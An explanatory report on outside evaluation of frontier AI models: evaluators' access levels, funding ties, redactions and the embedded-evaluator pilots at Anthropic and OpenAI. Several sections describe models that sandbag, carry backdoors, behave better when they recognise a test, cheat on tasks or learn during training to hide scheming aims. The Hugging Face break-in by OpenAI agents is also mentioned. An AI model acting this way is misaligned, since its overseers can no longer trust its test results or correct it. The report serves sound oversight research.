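Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning may bring it back. Evaluators who can't fine-tune a model may therefore underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning may also help with sandbagging, since training a model to do its best on a task is more direct than asking it to. METR said after GPT-5 that evaluations would probably need stronger methods of this kind as models came closer to dangerous abilities.

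The case for looking inside models goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which Apollo Research introduced in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's full internals, and grey-box access falls somewhere in between. Sampling outputs is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only after thinking of the answer.

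Backdoors are even harder to find, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, perhaps an odd phrase. An evaluator who never guesses the phrase sees only good behaviour. With white-box access, the evaluator can use gradients to see which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, and can use that to guide the search instead of guessing. Most of the evidence that this works comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, so the size of the benefit there has to be extrapolated, which I think is reasonable.

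### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, so that evaluators and developers can describe an arrangement in the same terms:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | outputs and reasoning, earlier checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | system prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, a description of the safeguards | at least 20 |
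| AL2 | also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the safety filters' responses | also the methods behind internal tests | at least 20 |
| AL3 | also full internals and control over how fine-tuning works | also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | more than 20 |

They match these levels to three phrases in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading of the Code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it exactly. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

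None of the five evaluations clearly meets even AL1 in full. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol comes close on access to the model, but METR does not say how long it had. Three others fell short of the Code's 20 working days. METR had 15 with GPT-5, the week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at most five, and UK AISI had three with Claude Opus 4.6. The Gemini 1.5 Pro groups may have had enough time, but Google's description mentions control over filters but not a helpful-only version.

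Government institutes have sometimes had more access when they tested safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and details of their design, which is AL2 access for that part of the system. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer the rest of AL2 today without much risk. Because Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, some private arrangements may already give evaluators more access than they assume.

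### When the model recognises the test

More access to outputs helps less if the model behaves differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations must allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically about it. Suppose a one-off test would catch an unsuspecting dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, but the model recognises three tests in four and behaves well in those. The test's *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Repeating the test helps if recognition varies by chance from run to run. It doesn't help if something in the format always reveals the test, because the model will then behave well in every run.

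The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which researchers edited o3's reasoning partway through a task. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Evaluators with ordinary access could not have run the experiment because they cannot rewrite the model's reasoning. The model still misbehaved fairly often with those passages in place, so a test can still reveal misbehaviour in a model that recognises it.

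Evaluators who read a model's reasoning can find only the suspicions of being tested that are written there. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview by examining its internal activity, and found signs of evaluation awareness 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent in the written reasoning. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal activity into text, found such signs in 16 per cent of cases where the model had written nothing about a test. These methods can make mistakes, so the figures are estimates. Anthropic produced them using access that outside evaluators generally lack.

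The problem of evaluation awareness also seems to be growing. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. The models differ too much to show a clear trend, but soon afterwards the problem kept Apollo Research from properly assessing Claude Opus 4.6. The essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises Anthropic for treating this as a procedural footnote rather than an alarm.

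Apollo Research wants "access parity", meaning that outside evaluators get the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. For example, Anthropic has dampened a model's internal signals associated with being tested and found somewhat more of certain kinds of misbehaviour. Under parity, an outside evaluator could do this too, perhaps through a connection that never exposes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

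### Testing only the final version

Even evaluators with full access to a finished model may be too late to detect scheming. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection in its final version if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can understand its reasoning well enough to predict how it would act in other situations. Earlier in training, the same model may have chosen less well, or its reasoning may have been easier to understand.

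Suppose a model starts writing, halfway through training, that it should please the grader now so that it can pursue its own aims later. The developer notices and adds examples of nicer reasoning, and the passages disappear. The training may have removed the aim or only taught the model not to write about it. An evaluator who sees only the final version can't easily tell which. One who also has the earlier checkpoint, the added examples and a record of why the developer added them has a much better chance. Apollo Research worries most that many such repairs, each reasonable, could together train models to look good.

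Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks the possibility is enough to justify assessing models then. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the argument holds even if scheming is rare, as long as some evidence exists during training and is gone by the end.

Internal use creates a similar problem. METR said that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access, because the risks it was studying could arise from use inside OpenAI or theft of the model. It therefore tried to judge whether its conclusions would also hold for somewhat more capable models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected six months ahead and estimated a pessimistic time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. That June, GPT-5.6 Sol measured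 about 11.3 hours under METR's standard method, but far above the projection if METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated or counted them as successes. A safety margin can therefore partly make up for late access, but only if evaluators can measure new models well enough to tell whether the margin has held.

UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals instead, for example when a model in training overtakes the best existing one, or after a major update to a released product. The embedded pilots of late 2026 also aim to give evaluators earlier access.

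### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and white-box access could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct its weights. A list of weaknesses in the safety filters would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Attackers also target evaluators directly. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

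Outside testing also takes staff time. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant scientific and engineering support, and its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Staff have to keep an unreleased model running for outsiders while colleagues are still changing it. Long tests can delay a release, and if the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime, the evaluators may have tested a model rather different from the one customers get.

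Protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to withhold a model's internals than to limit testing to a week. An evaluator who has had black-box access for five days will usually learn few additional secrets in another fifteen. The extra days mostly require staff time and cause delay, which a developer can weigh openly against the value of a better test.

Structured access is the most practical way to protect developers' secrets. Evaluators run approved kinds of analysis through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as raw reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model, from secrets that can be stated in a sentence, such as a new training method. Developers can protect bulk data by keeping the analysis on their own machines and limiting how much data leaves them.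 They have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements to protect the shorter secrets, because an evaluator can't unlearn them. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with data from a short stretch between two checkpoints, because a leak would do less damage.

A developer could also run the evaluator's tests itself and send back the results. But Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train the next model on them, even by accident, and the test would lose much of its value. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer, could let a test run on a model without either side seeing the other's material. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Charnock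 and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and less troublesome before developers can rely on them at scale.

None of these tools gives evaluators more time. Developers would have to delay releases or let evaluators start earlier. Apollo Research argues that assessments during training need not delay a release, because they can run alongside the training.

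## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside evaluators?

Even an evaluator with plenty of time and access may produce a misleading report if it depends on the company it evaluates. Developers choose most of their outside evaluators, give some of them money or free computing, hire their staff, and often have a say in what they publish. These ties give developers opportunities to distort findings. There is much less evidence that they have done so, though the most likely form of influence, an evaluator deciding to soften its criticism a little, would leave no record.

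### The developer's choice

In autumn 2026 OpenAI picked Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its embedded pilot. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered them credible partners. Anthropic picked METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits of large developers, but the companies will still hire the auditors. The law requires developers to "annually retain a third party", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

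A developer that chooses its evaluators can influence the results without asking for edits. It can pick a group whose methods it likes, or invite tests for biological danger but not for manipulation. OpenAI says outside teams apply their own methods in open-ended testing, but OpenAI still chooses the teams. The choice is fairly narrow, though, because few groups do this work. A developer that dropped METR after a bad result would struggle to find a replacement with the same reputation.

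*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study of 75 public system cards, gives the best count of who does the testing. The researchers traced the evaluations cited in the cards to the organisations behind them, and then to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68 per cent were internal and about 166 were external, or roughly two external evaluations per card. The same outside evaluators recur in different developers' cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

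The researchers could map only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may fund more of this work than the study shows. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their depth, since an automated question set and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 could each count as one. Comparing the funding pattern with chance is a weak test because few donors pay for AI evaluation, so the money would probably look concentrated even if none of them wanted anything in return. The mapping can't show whether funding biases results. That would require comparing the findings of evaluators with and without developer money on the same models. Other fields do have evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit.

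### Money and free computing

The four groups in OpenAI's pilot have very different finances:

| Evaluator | Main disclosed income | Financial ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | no money from AI companies, but "significant free tokens" |
| Apollo Research | fees for its work; it also sells a monitoring product | generally asks for market-rate pay from the organisations it works for |
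| Transluce | includes donations from developers' staff | 6 per cent of 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from Anthropic employees |
| Goodfire | venture capital | Anthropic invested in 2025 |

METR has the strictest rule of the four. It can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It names many of its donors, without amounts, and one of them is UK AISI, so a system card that cites both organisations is citing two evaluators with a financial tie. The free tokens developers give METR are a smaller concern than cash, because if a developer stopped supplying them, METR could still buy access to public models, though not to unreleased ones.

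Apollo Research charges for its work because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars Apollo from accepting pay that depends on the outcome, or any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Hoping for repeat business could still make an evaluator more lenient. Apollo also sells a tool for monitoring AI agents, which creates the opposite temptation because worrying findings about agents help to sell it.

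Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 38 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from people who worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, all as unrestricted donations. Those donors may own shares that would lose value after a damaging report, but they may also have donated because they wanted tougher scrutiny of their employers. Transluce gives no funder editorial control and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026.

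Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and that OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, it owns part of a company that is assessing its main rival. Any bias would then probably make the findings about OpenAI harsher. The companies' announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

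Evaluators that refuse developers' money still depend on other donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Grants often cover several years but appear in the accounts all at once, so the fall may look worse than it was. Even so, an organisation with such uneven income would find it hard to risk offending a major donor.

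### FrontierMath

The best-known case of late disclosure is FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. The research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024, when the leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support that day in a revised version of its paper, but this became widely known only in January, after a post on LessWrong. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

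Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check the results.

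In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10 per cent. The public model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably given its version more computing power, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The contract's documented effect was that readers saw an impressive score on what looked like an independent test, without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. FrontierMath measures capability, but a developer could create the same false impression with a safety benchmark.

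### Future access and joint research

An evaluator that studies unreleased models needs developers to invite it back. Bak-Coleman lists this among the conflicts of interest that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research organisations, fails to address in its standard for independent evaluations. Suppose a test detects a danger 80 per cent of the time, but the evaluator, worried about its next invitation, tones down one adverse finding in four until it reads like a pass. The test then gives a warning for only 60 per cent of dangerous models. By the earlier calculation, this raises the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent.

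Some evaluators depend more than others on their relationships with AI developers. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, finds the tension between access and honesty "pretty concerning". But he says Redwood isn't very dependent on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". METR depends on such relationships much more for its work on unreleased models.

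Even so, METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". The next month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

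This is good evidence that METR can publish criticism and keep working with Anthropic. It can't show whether METR would have been harsher if it had nothing to lose. As Gyges (2026) emphasises in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Anthropic can also still end the arrangement.

Joint research can make evaluators more dependent on developers. Apollo Research's experiment on o3's reasoning needed OpenAI's cooperation, and a group that wants more such projects has a scientific reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if no money changes hands. It may also evaluate a model trained with a technique it helped to study, and so partly judge its own work. An evaluator could reduce this problem by assigning the research and the evaluation to different people. The partnership evidently didn't stop Apollo from reporting bad news, such as its findings about GPT-5.5's lying.

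### Staff who change sides

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, after three years there, to found METR. She told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues or still own shares in the company, but also knows where its weaknesses are likely to be.

Future jobs are more worrying, because the evaluator has something to gain during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman found that one person working on METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of research was discussing a job with the company. The checklist in the Forum's standard covers only simultaneous employment, so METR could truthfully answer "No", though it disclosed the talks elsewhere. The whole team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so one person could have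 influenced the work considerably.

Bak-Coleman also cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report. The report covered OpenAI, but METR's checklist for it doesn't mention his earlier job. Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman argues that people in other fields are routinely asked about recent ties like these. The journal PNAS, for instance, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

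Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are personal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the legal standard for accountants, it would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

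None of these examples includes evidence that the person changed a finding, but they show that current disclosure rules miss ties a reasonable reader would want to know about.

### The dispute over shared funders

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the field as a whole. Many evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long paid for research on catastrophic AI risk. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires investing in AI companies while also funding charities, the charities funding evaluators, and staff moving freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the Forum's members, previously worked at OpenAI, at a university centre funded by effective altruists and at a philanthropy from the same movement.

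Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust" in an assessment. Most people would distrust an environmental watchdog if its donors had invested in the oil companies it watched. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but still thinks the structure would undermine public trust.

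This objection combines two concerns about opposite biases. Donors with shares in AI companies might prefer mild findings, while donors who believe that AI could destroy humanity might prefer alarming ones, or more attention to loss of control than to everyday harms. Neither concern shows whether a particular report is biased, or in which direction.

Shared funding probably matters most when several evaluators agree. If the same donors chose METR, Apollo and Transluce because they worry about the same dangers, the three may overlook the same things, even if every evaluator is honest. Three clean results could then be little stronger evidence of safety than one. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* recommends a wider range of funders, which would help.

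Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. An official who believes this may give a release too little credit for a good test.

### Nondisclosure and redaction

METR says that, as of February 2026, it protected developers' secrets by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, giving unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda", and having new staff practise answering awkward questions. It also told staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information. For example, they were to avoid saying, except in official communication, that no lab has anything close to a particular capability. METR needs rules like these to get access, but they also mean that the outsiders who know most about unreleased models can't easily correct misleading public claims about those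 models.

Developers' rights over METR's reports have varied, and they have used them to very different extents:

| METR's report in 2026 | What the developer could do | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | decide which non-public evidence METR could publish, with no editorial control | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | block conclusions that relied on non-public information | no change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
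| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | veto the review or redact any part | no redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic | redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A developer can have a broad right to suppress a review without visibly changing it. Anthropic could have suppressed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they changed none of their conclusions. The possibility of a veto can still affect what evaluators write, and readers would never learn about a review that a developer had vetoed.

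Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The assessment states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. As far as anyone can tell, the redactions did not change that verdict. METR also published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

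METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

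### Public conclusions from private facts

Shlegeris calls this kind of work "evidence-laundering", meaning that an assessor turns private evidence into a conclusion that others can see. Shlegeris doesn't mean the term as an accusation and expects to replace it because it sounds like one. A report fits the term if its conclusion relies on facts it doesn't state. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 7 of 10 attacks, readers have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they can interpret the number themselves. They have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well if it reports only that private evidence looks reassuring.

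Shlegeris also separates producing facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing evidence that mostly comes from the company. The two need different skills, and Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. Shlegeris counts both METR's review of Anthropic's earlier sabotage report and Redwood's review of how OpenAI had trained its models' reasoning as analysis, and says only METR's relied on company secrets. Bucknall and colleagues argue that it is hard to fully trust an evaluation's independence or results unless the evaluators' own secrets are protected.

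An assessor must also decide how to treat missing evidence. If it makes a best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from staying silent. If it assumes the worst, the company can say the assessor doesn't know what is going on. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and that some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible.

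Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If they publish it, rival companies can copy what works, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, can join the debate over safety standards. People can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

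Anthropic argues for confidential review because some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows evaluators this information and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

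Confidential review can produce useful information, since nobody could have calculated the 1.97 from Anthropic's public report. But confidentiality makes the evaluator's independence much more important. An expert who distrusts METR's donors or staff could check its reasoning if the evidence were public, but most of the key evidence is redacted, so the expert can only decide how far to trust METR. For the assessment of research pace, the expert also has to consider that one of the assessors was discussing a job with Anthropic.

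## What came of the promise to give evaluators an employee's access?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access employees have. By early December Anthropic had given METR something close to this, though it kept the right to redact METR's reports. OpenAI had agreed to four narrower pilots and was publicly arguing with one of its evaluators over how narrow they were.

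### The September pledges

METR had already done something similar for a single incident. It read thousands of logs and worked on company laptops when it helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive made the first offer of lasting access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that he was also opening the company's safety practices to outsiders. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal, IT之家 reports, but that is a much weaker commitment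 than promising to carry it out.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. An ordinary test before release would arguably satisfy that wording, so a company could keep this pledge and still break the promise Altman made.

"Employee-like" is also vague, because employees' access varies. An accountant at OpenAI presumably can't read training logs, while a safety researcher can read many of them and ask a colleague what they mean. Evaluators want the safety researcher's kind of access. Apollo Research called it "employee-equivalent" at the end of September, and argued that nobody could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model.

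### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said it had investigated first, called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. A second Chinese report, 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), adds that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on access to sensitive information and going outside its procedures.

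The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and tell three rather different stories:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes that investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI still writing its policies as the work went on, and maintains that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.
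- Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it. IT failed to do so. Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

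All three also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies in force at the time. Both sides could be partly right, since a person can break a written rule while doing what colleagues have long treated as normal. Neither news reports nor the letter names the organisation that allegedly received the information, but Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did keep METR as one of the four groups it chose in November, but the worry about access was harder to dismiss.

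The dismissals matter for outside evaluation whichever side is right, because much of what an employee knows comes from colleagues. If staff fear they could lose their jobs for talking frankly with an evaluator, the evaluator will learn less, however generous the formal terms. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside groups. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that the labs alone currently control what the public finds out about their safety incidents. That is too strong for an incident with an outside victim, since Hugging Face could give its own account, but it fairly describes problems that stay inside a company.

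### What Anthropic delivered

When Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October, six METR staff already had company laptops, desks in its offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic says their access to those tools roughly matches that of its own risk assessment team, a more useful comparison than "employee". It also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

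*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the publication terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

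Anthropic made a real concession when it gave up its veto, the power to suppress METR's whole review of the company's section on misalignment. This also comes close to what would count as a sign of good faith under the standard in the LessWrong essay on frame control.

The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic make these terms look less clear-cut. METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing their content. If the October terms applied to this assessment, the "narrow" categories were very broad in practice. But METR may have done the work under an older agreement, in which case the October terms may not yet have been tested on a report with so much sensitive evidence.

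Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison works for daily access but not for authority, because a bank can't choose or remove its examiners, and Anthropic can do both. Critics quoted by IT之家 raised possible conflicts of interest, pointed to the auditing industry's record, and called for stronger government regulation.

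Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be seen keeping its promise. It was preparing to go public at a valuation that IT之家 puts at more than $2 trillion, and its presentation to investors covered its safety measures at length. Outside evaluation could plausibly influence investors' decisions this way, but this doesn't show that METR's presence persuaded anyone to buy.

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator getting the promised access. SecureBio and Accenture may have different terms. Anthropic says it is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

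### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table gives the agreements' main terms, with a dash where a term is unconfirmed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and reward hacking is when the model earns the reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
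|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | four months, six people | – | six weeks from early December | – |
| Question | Do models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do the model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
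| Access | selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | a handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected evaluations; many transcripts | model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
| Contact with staff | people OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in substance to others | – | – | works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
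| Payment | – | none, under METR's general policy | none, but OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Limits on publication | nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately | – | nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | – |
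| Route of appeal | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee | – |

Similar terms may exist in some of the places marked with a dash, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes common protocols for disputes, staff conversations, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

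For Apollo and Transluce, at least, these terms are better than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier. The sample contract clauses OpenAI published in November 2025 required an evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything, and made the terms of the contract confidential. Under the pilots, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers what conditions they worked under and how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

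The remaining limits could still matter a good deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof, perhaps in the logs. The rule is sensible because one employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the informal remarks that make working inside a company valuable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

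Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish its results for that model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so it may learn about a danger from internal use that the public report can't mention. The absence of warnings about such models in the public report is therefore not evidence that they are safe. The committee also hears final appeals, so Transluce can describe a dispute in public but can't appeal to anyone outside OpenAI's own structure. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, although it may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

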